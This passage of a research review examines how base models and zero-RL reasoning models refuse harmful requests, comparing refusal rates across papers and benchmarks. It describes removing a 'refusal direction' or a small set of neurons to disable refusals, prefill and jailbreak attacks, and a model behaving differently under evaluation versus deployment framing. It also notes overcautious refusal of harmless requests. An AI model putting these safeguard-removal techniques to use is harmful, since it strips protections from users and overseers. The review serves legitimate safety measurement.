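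Ordinary text is enough to produce some refusals, and chatbot text probably makes them more polished and perhaps more frequent. It is less clear why ordinary text produces refusals. The paper's best guess is that people very often write online that they're sorry, they can't help, and they don't know how. Other commenters thought the label "assistant" caused the refusals, since a base model predicts what a character would say next, and an assistant in a story would probably balk at a crime, while a henchman might not. If the commenters are right, changing the label should change the refusal rate. Difficult harmless requests should also produce refusals if the paper's guess is right. The 3% refusal rate on harmless requests doesn't settle this, because those requests were mostly easy.

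### The refusal direction

Studying the models' internal activity can help show whether these refusals work the same way as a chatbot's. A language model represents each token at each layer as a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that a single direction in the space of these vectors controls refusal in each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

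To find the direction, they ran a chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the vectors for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They did this at every layer and at each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the response, which gave many candidates. They then tested the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind. The best one stopped refusals of harmful requests when they removed it, caused refusals of harmless requests when they added it, and otherwise changed the model little.

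Removing the direction means subtracting from every vector $x$ the part that lies along it:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top}x)$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. In Llama-3 8B Instruct, this lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1%. The share of responses that an automatic judge rated safe fell from 97% to 15%, so the model was giving real help and not just dropping the apology. Adding $r$ had the opposite effect. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

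Arditi and colleagues then looked for the same direction in four base models. The base models' vectors pointed strongly along the chat version's refusal direction when the instruction was harmful, and much less when it was harmless. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning uses a representation already built during pretraining, but they state that base models do not refuse harmful requests.

Most of the apparent conflict with the 48% figure comes from the difference in prompts. Arditi and colleagues gave the base models a bare instruction followed by a line break, with no user or assistant. A base model will often continue such a prompt with another instruction, which is the behaviour they describe. In this experiment they measured internal vectors, not the refusal rate. Kissane and colleagues set up a dialogue in which an assistant was due to speak next. A base model can represent a request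 as harmful in both settings, but only the dialogue includes an assistant who could refuse it. Arditi and colleagues say that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

Kissane and colleagues also found that adding the direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, but did not work on LLaMA 1.

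### How much fine-tuning inherits

Later work suggests that chat models inherit less of their refusal mechanism from base models than these results imply. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed a refusal direction separately in the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found little similarity between the two. The base model refused 21% of harmful requests. Removing its own direction only reduced this to 17%, although adding it on harmless requests raised refusals from 1% to 59%. The instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only reduced it to 95%.

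*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports something similar for Olmo 3, the family the Olmo RL-Zero models come from. The base and instruct directions have a cosine similarity of 0.155, where 1 would mean identical. That is about twice what chance would plausibly produce, so the base model contains a weak early version of the later mechanism. But the similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 checkpoints from late in pretraining, which suggests that more pretraining of the same kind would not have brought the two directions closer.

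These findings are compatible with those of Arditi and colleagues. In a base model, harmful and harmless prompts may differ along the chat model's refusal direction even if they differ more along another. Still, a base model's refusals probably rely on partly different mechanisms, so results about how training damages a chat model's refusals may not apply to zero RL.

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched the base versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B for a small set of neurons that could produce refusals without the rest. In each model they found a set containing less than 1% of the parameters. Switching it off cut refusals on HarmBench to below 1% and raised the harmful-response rate to around 90%, while switching off equally many random neurons had a much smaller effect. The search favoured sets whose removal would make the model comply, which partly explains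 the large effect. But the effect also appeared on requests the search hadn't used, so base-model refusals are probably not just noise.

The researchers also repeated the search on a single checkpoint of Llama-3-8B, and the resulting sets shared only 26% of their neurons on average. If many different sets of neurons can produce refusals, maths training might have to disturb several of them before the refusal rate falls.

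### How much the baseline varies

| Base model | Refusal rate on harmful requests | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 13% | Speaker labels only (Kissane and colleagues) |
| Pythia 12B | 100% | Speaker labels and Vicuna's introduction (Kissane and colleagues) |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | BeaverTails requests (Yu and colleagues) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | AdvBench requests (Du and colleagues) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | BeaverTails requests (Yu and colleagues) |
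| Llama-3-8B | 48% | BeaverTails requests (Yu and colleagues) |
| LLaMA 1 7B | About 50% | JailbreakBench requests (Kissane and colleagues) |

The two Pythia figures come from the same weights. The only change was Vicuna's introduction, which describes the assistant's answers as helpful, detailed and polite and doesn't mention refusing anything. Many of the added refusals were of the incompetent kind. A model that claimed to be unable to do anything would also score 100%, so we would need the refusal rate on harmless requests to tell how much of this figure is a response to harm. Kissane and colleagues warn against putting much weight on exact rates, since small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output considerably. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* found that changing the opening words of the response also makes Olmo 3's base model refuse more or less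 often.

A model that refuses often can still have a high harmful-response rate. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B refused most often of the three models but also had the highest harmful-response rate on HarmBench, at 48%. Mistral-7B refused a third as often and gave harmful responses to 42% of the HarmBench requests. The refusal rates in the table come from a different set of requests, so the two measures can't be added together.

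Pretraining data can also shift the baseline. To test this, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. For one model, they split each page into passages of around 100 words and inserted a small classifier's verdict after each passage, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. They added an end-of-text marker to each unsafe verdict so the model could learn to stop after writing something harmful.

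They then tested the base models on harmful requests rewritten as text to complete, which suits a model that was never trained on chats. The ordinary model gave harmful completions 9.89% of the time, and the model with inserted verdicts did so 2.92% of the time. A variant whose verdicts also included a short hint linking one passage to the next reduced the rate to 1.01%. No one had fine-tuned any of these models or rewarded them for harmlessness. The lower rates may not reflect more refusals, since a model that stops halfway through a harmful answer hasn't refused in the usual sense. Even the ordinary model's rate is low compared with those Yu and colleagues found, perhaps because the model is small and was trained on educational pages, although the tests also differ.

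Fine-tuning can weaken a safety habit that began in pretraining, even when the data is harmless. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary data without verdicts, then attacked them by writing the first few characters of a harmful answer for them. The model with verdicts in its pretraining data complied 65% of the time, compared with 64% for the model without them. When the fine-tuning data also contained verdicts, the rate fell to 7%. The team then took a model with verdicts at both stages and fine-tuned it on school maths problems, without the safeguards they otherwise used to preserve the habit. It complied with about 21% of direct harmful requests, compared with none when the safeguards were in place. This was supervised training, which tends to disturb a model's other behaviour more than reinforcement learning does, so the figure does not predict the effect of zero RL.

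Removing harmful text from pretraining data does not always stop a model from learning to give harmful answers. Li and colleagues built an artificial world of invented drugs and trained a small model on text that never explained how to cause a harmful effect. The model could still work out the answer by reversing facts about side effects. After fine-tuning, it refused direct requests, but when the researchers supplied the start of the response, it correctly answered 31% of the harmful questions. A base model trained on carefully filtered data may therefore have harmful abilities that its first responses don't reveal, and a reward for better reasoning could plausibly make those abilities more usable.

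### What "no safety training" means for a zero RL model

R1-Zero had no safety training, but it probably began with some tendency to refuse. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, probably learned some refusals from answers written by OpenAI's models, which *DeepSeek-R1* reports were in the base model's web data, and others from ordinary pages in which people say no. In this respect it is closer to Gemma 2 than to LLaMA 1, but its size and data differ too much from either model's to estimate its refusal rate from theirs.

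The reward may therefore not be the reason a zero RL model refuses or complies with a request. Finding out requires comparing the model with its own base model, using the same prompt for both. The word "solves" in R1-Zero's template might encourage compliance, but the template also describes an assistant, which the Pythia result suggests can raise refusals sharply. SimpleRL-Zoo instead trained some of its models on a bare question that mentions no assistant. If a researcher tests the base model with one of these prompts and the trained model with the other, the change of prompt could easily have a larger effect than the reward.

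Zero RL may also affect some types of refusal more than others. If an outcome reward teaches a model not to give up on maths problems, it is more likely to remove claims of inability than objections to harm. Base models that refuse mostly by claiming inability, as Pythia often did, may therefore lose more of their refusals than models that learned a chatbot's objections from web text. Part of that loss would come from the model becoming more capable, since a model is less likely to say it can't do a task once it can.

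## What has been reported about DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero

No one appears to have published a test of how DeepSeek-R1-Zero or Open-Reasoner-Zero responds to harmful requests. DeepSeek left R1-Zero out of its safety report, and outside researchers have mostly tested R1 and smaller models trained to imitate it. Claims about R1-Zero's harmlessness are therefore based either on how it was trained or on results for R1, which was trained very differently.

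### DeepSeek's safety report

DeepSeek's safety report is in the supplement to the 2025 *Nature* version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The report compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3 (the instruct model built on DeepSeek-V3-Base), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, and Qwen2.5 72B Instruct. None of its tables includes R1-Zero, V3-Base or R1's three intermediate checkpoints (Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3).

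The testing was otherwise extensive. DeepSeek used six public benchmarks, including HarmBench, and wrote 1,120 questions of its own, half in Chinese and half in English, on 28 topics ranging from gambling to academic ethics. It also translated questions into 50 languages and combined others with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o classified each response to the in-house questions as unsafe, safe (a relevant answer with suitable warnings) or rejected. A test of R1-Zero would also need a category for incoherent responses.

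DeepSeek could have included R1-Zero in its safety evaluation, because it ran two of the six public benchmarks and all the in-house tests itself. It took the scores for the other four benchmarks from HELM, an independent leaderboard. The same supplement gives R1-Zero's scores on 20 benchmarks of knowledge, coding, mathematics and other skills. DeepSeek also trained two smaller zero RL models from Qwen bases, each for about 10,000 steps, but published only their scores in mathematics, science and coding.

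### Outside tests

Independent safety studies have also omitted both models. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) tested R1, a Llama model distilled from it, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's o3-mini. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) compared R1 with V3 and two small instruct models.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) covers nine reasoning models, most of which were trained on written-out reasoning at some stage. One of them, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, was trained only with reinforcement learning, but the paper lists its starting model as "Qwen3", which could mean either the base or the instruct model.

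Hu and colleagues report Open-Reasoner-Zero's results on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and two broad tests of knowledge. None of these tests contains harmful requests. Anyone can download the trained models, so results on harmful requests are missing because researchers chose to test other things.

### R1-Zero outside mathematics and code

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero performs poorly on other tasks, including writing and open-domain question answering. It also reports that the model's responses are hard to read and sometimes mix English and Chinese within one chain of thought. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a judge model to compare answers to everyday requests with a reference model's answers, R1-Zero had a win rate of 24.7%, compared with 70.0% for V3 and 87.6% for R1.

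R1-Zero's instruction following also seems to have got worse during training. V3-Base scored 58.6% on the IFEval test and R1-Zero scored 46.6%. All ten SimpleRL-Zoo models improved on the same test, so zero RL can improve instruction following but does not reliably do so. R1-Zero's lower score is only weak evidence against a general drive to comply, because a model that tried harder to follow instructions could still fail the test's format checks if it drifted into another language.

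Each of these weaknesses could distort a refusal test. Poor readability makes it hard for a judge to tell whether a response is a refusal, a failed attempt or usable instructions. *Self-Jailbreaking* uses a 1-to-5 scoring guide from the UK and US AI safety institutes. A response that adds little useful detail gets a 1, whether or not the model refused, and the study counts any score above 1 as harmful. R1-Zero could therefore get a good safety score by writing nonsense.

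When a response mixes languages, an English keyword list would miss a refusal in Chinese, and a judge that reads Chinese poorly could miss dangerous details. The language may also affect the model's behaviour. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 often skipped its chain of thought when they asked about cultural values in Chinese, but reasoned for roughly 500 to 700 tokens when they asked in English. If R1-Zero behaves similarly, its refusal rate could depend on the language it drifts into.

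Weak writing would make R1-Zero look safer on requests for text, such as a fake news article or a threatening message, because a judge may not count a clumsy attempt as harmful even though the model fully complied. Poor open-domain answers would have the same effect on requests for factual instructions, because a judge might mark wrong instructions as harmless even though the model was willing to give correct ones.

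Safety scores also depend on which part of the response is judged. In DeepSeek's safety report, R1's HarmBench safety score is 35.0 when its full output is judged and 58.0 when the chain of thought is hidden. Zhou and colleagues found that R1's chain of thought usually determines whether the final answer is a refusal, whereas models without one tend to refuse immediately. A test that checks only the first few words for an apology could therefore miss many of R1-Zero's refusals.

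### Why R1's results don't apply to R1-Zero

Despite the names, DeepSeek trained R1 from V3-Base rather than from R1-Zero, so R1-Zero influenced R1 only through the text that DeepSeek kept for training. DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of worked examples, including some R1-Zero responses that people had corrected, and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to help produce about 800,000 training examples, 200,000 of them unrelated to reasoning. Then, as Marjanović and colleagues point out, it went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned that on the new examples.

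The last stage was 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. For the final 400, DeepSeek added general requests and rewards from models that score helpfulness and safety. The stage raised the AlpacaEval score from 62.1% to 87.6%, so it had a large effect on how the model handles ordinary requests and could easily have changed how it handles harmful ones too.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Published results on harmful requests |
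|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | None | None found |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning with accuracy and format rewards | None found |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Many |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with accuracy, language, helpfulness and safety rewards | Many |

R1 may refuse a request because of the safety reward, and it may comply because of the outcome reward, the supervised examples, or too little safety training. R1's overall refusal rate isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

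### R1 compared with V3

R1 and V3 come from the same base model, so comparing them is a tempting shortcut. In April 2025, Marjanović and colleagues gave both models 200 HarmBench requests. Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, flagged 30% of R1's responses and 18% of V3's as harmful. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Half of the gap between R1 and V3 comes from requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs. The percentages imply that R1 gave harmful responses to 13 of these 28 requests, and V3 to one. The models were much closer on misinformation (20 of 34 for R1 and 17 for V3), and they tied on harassment at one of 19. If R1 were more willing to comply in general, the gap would more likely appear across all the categories, although better reasoning may also help most with requests about chemistry.

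The paper at one point describes V3 as R1's "base counterpart", but V3 is an instruct model. R1 and V3 differ in their supervised data, their preference training, the amount of outcome reward and whether they write a chain of thought before answering. Any of these differences could produce a 12-point gap. In DeepSeek's own HarmBench test, V3 scored 67.0 for safety. R1 scored 32 points lower with its reasoning visible and 9 points lower with it hidden. DeepSeek attributes much of R1's poor score to copyright, since R1 would write out song lyrics on request.

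Other tests give conflicting results on which model is safer. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that R1 refused more risky questions than V3. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested later versions of both models and found almost no difference on 120 direct requests, but R1 resisted jailbreaks better. In DeepSeek's jailbreak test of the earlier versions, V3 had resisted much better than R1.

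| Test | Measure | R1 | V3 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, 200 requests | Harmful responses | 30.0% | 18.0% | Marjanović and colleagues |
| 1,120 in-house questions | Unsafe responses | 25.2% | 17.6% | DeepSeek's safety report |
| In-house questions with jailbreaks | Unsafe responses | 85.9% | 36.4% | DeepSeek's safety report |
| AirBench, 5,694 requests | Safe responses | 51.6% | 38.8% | Zhou and colleagues |
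| Misuse of a code interpreter, 500 requests | Safe responses | 49.6% | 82.2% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Risky questions in Chinese | Refusals | 67.6% | 59.8% | *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* |
| 120 harmful requests, later versions | Successful requests | 30.0% | 30.8% | *FlagEval Findings Report* |
| 96 jailbreaks, later versions | Successful jailbreaks | 39.6% | 66.7% | *FlagEval Findings Report* |

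The DeepSeek figures in the table are for the models alone. DeepSeek's online service adds a filter that checks flagged conversations and can retract them, which cuts R1's unsafe rate on the in-house questions from 25.2% to 8.5%. People who download the weights don't get this filter.

R1's own training run could provide a cleaner comparison. The first 1,300 steps of its last stage used only reasoning questions. Comparing Dev3, the model just before that stage, with a checkpoint from step 1,300 would show how mostly outcome-based rewards change a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek has published no safety results for either model.

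### A direct test of R1-Zero

Researchers could use the released weights to run a much better experiment by sending the same harmful requests to DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero, which differ only in the zero RL run. The comparison would still measure the effect of the whole recipe, including the format reward and the template, but it would exclude the supervised data and safety rewards that make R1 hard to interpret.

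R1-Zero and V3-Base should both be tested in R1-Zero's training template. They should then be tested in a plain dialogue with only speaker labels, because a small change of prompt can sharply shift a base model's refusal rate, as happened with Pythia. If R1-Zero refuses less than V3-Base in the template but not in the plain dialogue, it has probably learned to refuse less only in that template.

The requests should include harmless ones of similar difficulty. If zero RL only removed claims of inability, the model would refuse both kinds of request less often. A drop in refusals of harmful requests alone would be better evidence that training had weakened the model's objections to harm.

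Each request needs several sampled responses and a generous length limit. DeepSeek found that always choosing the most likely next token makes long-reasoning models repeat themselves more, so it samples with some randomness. It also allows up to 32,768 tokens, and a tighter limit could cut R1-Zero off before it reached its final answer. With 200 requests and one response to each, a fall in refusals from 30% to 20% would be about 2.3 standard errors if the two sets of responses were independent, so several hundred requests would be safer.

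Judges who read both English and Chinese should first mark whether each response is coherent, without considering whether it is safe. They should then mark refusals and harmful content separately, in both the chain of thought and the final answer. The study should publish the full counts, including incoherent responses, because the refusal rate among coherent responses can change even when the number of refusals does not. In the hypothetical example from the first section, the model refuses 20 of 100 requests both before and after training, but its coherent responses rise from 60 to 85, so its refusal rate among coherent responses falls from 33% to 24%.

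The hardware required may be one reason nobody has published this test. At one byte per parameter, the weights of each DeepSeek model take up about 671 gigabytes, more than eight 80-gigabyte graphics cards can hold. The 7-billion-parameter version of Open-Reasoner-Zero fits on a single card. Open-Reasoner-Zero's template already contains the tag that opens the chain of thought, so the base model's prompt would need to include the same tag. That base model, Qwen2.5-7B, refused 35% of harmful requests in tests by Yu and colleagues, so the rate has room to rise or fall.

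## SimpleRL-Zoo models compared with their base models on harmful requests

Cho and colleagues compared smaller zero RL models with their base models on harmful requests. Nobody has published this comparison for R1-Zero. After training on maths, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful responses about as often as before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave fewer, probably because its answers contained less usable detail, not because it refused more. A later test of the Olmo 3 RL-Zero models found no consistent rise in harmful responses after training on maths or code.

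### The models and the requests

Cho and colleagues compare six RL-trained models with the models they were trained from. Two are SimpleRL-Zoo models, which Zeng and colleagues trained with GRPO from the base models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was pretrained on much more mathematics than Qwen2.5-7B. Cho and colleagues trained a third model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with REINFORCE++. Only these three are zero RL models, because the other three started from instruct models. CodeR1 is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on coding, and Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on maths.

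According to the paper's main text, the team's own runs used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but the appendix lists the harder MATH training set.

The 1,418 harmful requests come from five sets. I-BeaverTails has 1,000 requests, which cover many kinds of harm. I-CoNa has 178 instructions to write hate speech, and I-Controversial has 40 requests on polarising topics such as immigration. I-PhysicalSafety has 100 requests that could lead to physical injury, and Q-Harm has 100 harmful questions.

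Every model received the requests in the same template, which has no system message, labels the user and the assistant, and starts the assistant's reply with "Let's think step by step." That sentence steers the models, although Cho and colleagues chose the minimal format to avoid doing so. It commits the assistant to working on the request, so it probably lowers the refusal rate both before and after training. When the team removed the sentence and retested their 32-billion-parameter model, its harmfulness scores changed.

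The HarmBench judge is instructed not to count vague or very short examples of the harmful behaviour, and to count a response to a request for malicious code only if it contains code. The other judge, a smaller model, scores each response from 0 (safest) to 4. Neither judge records refusals or incoherent answers.

### The pooled result

For each request, the researchers subtracted the base model's result from the trained model's, then pooled the differences. They analyzed the scores with a paired t-test and the rates with a method designed for paired yes-or-no data.

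Across the six RL pairs, the harmful-response rate fell by 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.1 to −2.3. The average score fell by 0.019, with an interval from −0.040 to 0.006. For two models that other developers had trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, the harmful-response rate rose on average by 24.8 points and the score by 0.83.

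Cho and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards maintains safety, citing p-values of 1.000 for the rate and 0.971 for the score. Their one-sided test checked only whether harm had increased. P-values near 1 therefore mean that the pooled data give no sign of an increase, but they aren't evidence that nothing changed. The confidence interval for the rate lies entirely below zero. Taken at face value, the pooled result is a small improvement in safety, which a strictly neutral reward would not produce.

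### The two SimpleRL-Zoo models

The two models that Zeng and colleagues trained are the best test of zero RL in the study because both improved greatly at maths, so stable harm rates could not be explained by training having had no effect. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B went from 64.6% to 78.2% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 63.6% to 80.2%.

The table gives the HarmBench judge's harmful-response rates, with the standard error of each change in brackets.

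| Requests | Qwen2.5-7B before | After | Change in points | Qwen2.5-Math-7B before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-BeaverTails (1,000) | 26.1% | 28.2% | +2.1 (2.0) | 62.6% | 52.6% | −10.0 (2.2) |
| I-CoNa (178) | 15.7% | 16.9% | +1.2 (3.9) | 41.6% | 30.9% | −10.7 (5.1) |
| I-Controversial (40) | 15.0% | 15.0% | 0.0 (7.9) | 50.0% | 39.7% | −10.3 (11.0) |
| I-PhysicalSafety (100) | 45.0% | 55.0% | +10.0 (7.1) | 76.0% | 78.4% | +2.4 (5.9) |
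| Q-Harm (100) | 29.0% | 33.0% | +4.0 (6.5) | 52.0% | 48.6% | −3.4 (7.1) |
| All 1,418 | 26.0% | 28.6% | +2.6 (1.6) | 59.8% | 51.0% | −8.8 (1.8) |

These standard errors combine the published errors for the two models as if their responses were independent. Both models answered the same requests, so the true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller.

For Qwen2.5-7B, only the changes on I-BeaverTails and I-PhysicalSafety exceed their standard errors, and neither reaches twice its standard error, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously. The rate didn't fall on any of the five sets, and the overall rise is 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a small increase. The scoring judge's results suggest the opposite. Its average score on the hate speech requests fell from 1.25 to 0.89, about three standard errors, and on the other sets it fell or hardly changed. This could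 happen if the model rambled into abuse less often while finishing more of the instructions it started, but there are no counts of incoherent responses to check this.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B changed more. Its score fell by 4.6 standard errors on I-BeaverTails and by 2.1 on the hate speech requests, while the other three changes were each smaller than one standard error. The HarmBench judge therefore detected a real difference between the base model and the trained one.

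More refusals probably don't explain the fall in the harmful-response rate. On I-BeaverTails, the two untrained base models differ by 36.5 points in harmful-response rate and by 1.2 in score. At that ratio, a 10-point fall in the rate should lower the score by about 0.33, but the score fell by only 0.04, from 2.90 to 2.86. If the model had begun refusing one more request in ten, the score should have fallen further. More likely, the responses remained objectionable but more of them became too vague, too short or too garbled to count as harmful under HarmBench's rules.

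Qwen2.5-Math-7B is an unusual model to generalise from. Zeng and colleagues found that zero RL lengthened the responses of all ten of their models except Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before RL, it also gave harmful responses more than twice as often as Qwen2.5-7B. A base model made for solving maths problems might work through a request for a threatening letter step by step, regardless of the RL reward.

### What the pooled figure hides

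Weighting each set by its number of requests gives the overall change for every pair:

| Starting model | Training | Rate before | Rate after | Change in rate (points) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo, maths | 26.0% | 28.6% | +2.6 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo, maths | 59.8% | 51.0% | −8.8 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | REINFORCE++, maths | 59.8% | 39.4% | −20.4 | −0.09 |
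| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CodeR1, code | 14.5% | 15.2% | +0.6 | −0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, maths | 14.5% | 16.9% | +2.3 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO, maths | 9.8% | 13.8% | +4.0 | +0.19 |

The six changes in rate average −3.3 points, which matches the published −3.2 apart from rounding. The average is negative only because the two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B became less harmful by this measure. The other four became more harmful, by 2.4 points on average.

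The REINFORCE++ model contributes most of it, and it is a poor example of successful zero RL. It scored 57.8% on MATH500, below the 63.6% of the base model. Its harmful-response rate on I-BeaverTails fell by 24.6 points, but its score there fell by only 0.14, when the ratio between the base models would imply a fall of about 0.8. This again looks more like a loss of usable content than a gain in refusals. (The paper's table of maths results lists this model under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the pooled figure only comes out right if it started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.)

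The narrow confidence interval is also misleading. It is based on thousands of individual responses, so it describes how precisely the study measured these six pairs. Predictions about another model would rest on only six examples, two of which share a starting model. Treating each pair as a single observation gives a 95% interval of about −13 to +7 points for the average change.

I-BeaverTails supplies 71% of the requests, so it dominates every total. The sets where a change in behaviour might matter most, such as physical safety, are too small to measure it well. With 100 requests, Qwen2.5-7B's rate would have to rise by about 14 points to reach two standard errors.

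Cho and colleagues also compared two training algorithms, GRPO and REINFORCE++, and reported only a slight difference. The scores support this, but by the HarmBench judge's count, the two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B are 14.6 points apart on I-BeaverTails, nearly seven standard errors, so the conclusion depends on the judge.

### The runs from instruct models

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, initially the safest model, showed the study's clearest increase in harmfulness. On I-BeaverTails, its harmful-response rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7% and its score from 1.09 to 1.35. Both changes are at least about four standard errors, and here the judges agree. Its maths performance on MATH500 barely improved, from 81.6% to 82.2%, so greater ability is unlikely to explain the rise.

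Among the models trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the maths model's harmful-response rate rose, but the increase could be due to chance. The judges gave different results for CodeR1, whose score on I-BeaverTails fell by 0.25 (4.6 standard errors) while its harmful-response rate stayed about the same.

Supervised fine-tuning of the same 32-billion-parameter model led to far more harmful responses than reinforcement learning did. The overall harmful-response rate was 13.8% after reinforcement learning, compared with 25.0% for OpenThinker-32B and 44.1% for s1.1-32B, which were both trained by supervised fine-tuning. But the supervised models had also improved much more at maths. Both scored above 90% on MATH500, and on AIME 2024 they scored 60.0% and 53.3%, compared with 16.7% for the RL model. A fair comparison would train with reinforcement learning until the maths gains were similar and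 then measure harm. The supervised models' harm rates are closer than the RL model's to the high rates in the *Self-Jailbreaking* study.

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, used a statistical test better suited to the question because it can support a claim of no change. They trained four instruct models on maths or code with GRPO and checked whether 60 measurements, including refusals of harmful requests, stayed within 5 points of their starting values. A measurement passed only if the data ruled out a larger shift. Of the 60, 47 passed, 3 clearly shifted and 10 were uncertain.

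By the same standard, Qwen2.5-7B's result in the SimpleRL-Zoo comparison would be uncertain. The 90% interval for its overall change runs from about −0.1 to +5.3 points, so it just includes a rise of 5 points. Using the paired data might narrow the interval enough to exclude a rise that large.

### The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested all five Olmo 3 RL-Zero models and their shared 7-billion-parameter base model. The safety tables that Ettinger and colleagues published with the models cover the Think and Instruct versions but not the RL-Zero models.

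The comparison used 436 requests from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harm, and 1,200 from AILuminate, an industry safety benchmark. Each model gave one response to each request, always choosing the most likely next token. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the final answer as safe or unsafe. SORRY-Bench's own judge, a fine-tuned Mistral model, separately assessed whether the response fulfilled the request.

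| Olmo 3 7B model | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate | Request fulfilled, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| RL-Zero, maths | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
| RL-Zero, general chat | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |
| RL-Zero, mixture | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |

Only the maths and code models had pure correctness rewards, and they show no general rise in harm over the base model. The maths model's unsafe rate is 3.9 points lower than the base model's on SORRY-Bench and 3.8 points higher on AILuminate. With standard errors of about 3.3 and 2.0 points, neither difference is convincing. The code model has lower unsafe rates on both benchmarks, but only the 13.3-point gap on SORRY-Bench is clear. Both models also fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the base model, as scored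 by SORRY-Bench's judge.

The other rewards had much larger effects. The general chat model, which learned from another model's judgement of response quality, helped with far more harmful requests than the base model, while the instruction-following model helped with far fewer. The instruction-following model's unsafe rate on AILuminate was slightly below the 15.3% of the finished Olmo 3 Think model, which had received safety training. If rewarding a model for obeying instructions simply made it more compliant, it should have helped with more harmful requests. The program that computes this reward checks only constraints such as length or format, so a refusal that meets them can get full reward, which may explain the result. But the study didn't count refusals, and a short, useless answer would also score as safe.

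### How much the prompt and the judge could explain

The main weakness of the Olmo comparison is that the prompts differed. Latif and colleagues gave the base model a plain text-completion prompt and the trained models their chat templates, so the effect of training can't be separated from the effect of the prompt. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the same Olmo 3 base model refused about 11 points more often when the prompt presented the request as coming from real deployment than when it presented the request as a safety evaluation. That difference is larger than the gap in unsafe rate between the maths model and the base model on either benchmark, and close to the code model's 13.3-point gap on SORRY-Bench.

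The differences among the trained models are harder to attribute to the prompt, because all five used chat templates. Compared with the maths model's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench, the instruction-following model's is about 25 points lower and the general chat model's is about 21 points higher. These models differ in both training data and rewards, so either or both could be responsible.

Cho and colleagues used one template throughout, which makes their comparison cleaner, but it still doesn't separate refusals from nonsense, which can raise or lower a harm rate. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) reports an unsafe rate of 73% for the base model Falcon3-7B, but attributes a large part of it to degenerate text that continues the prompt without really complying. A judge with rules like HarmBench's would probably mark much of the same text as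 harmless. If training makes a model more coherent, its harm rate could therefore fall under the first kind of judge and rise under the second, with no change in refusals.

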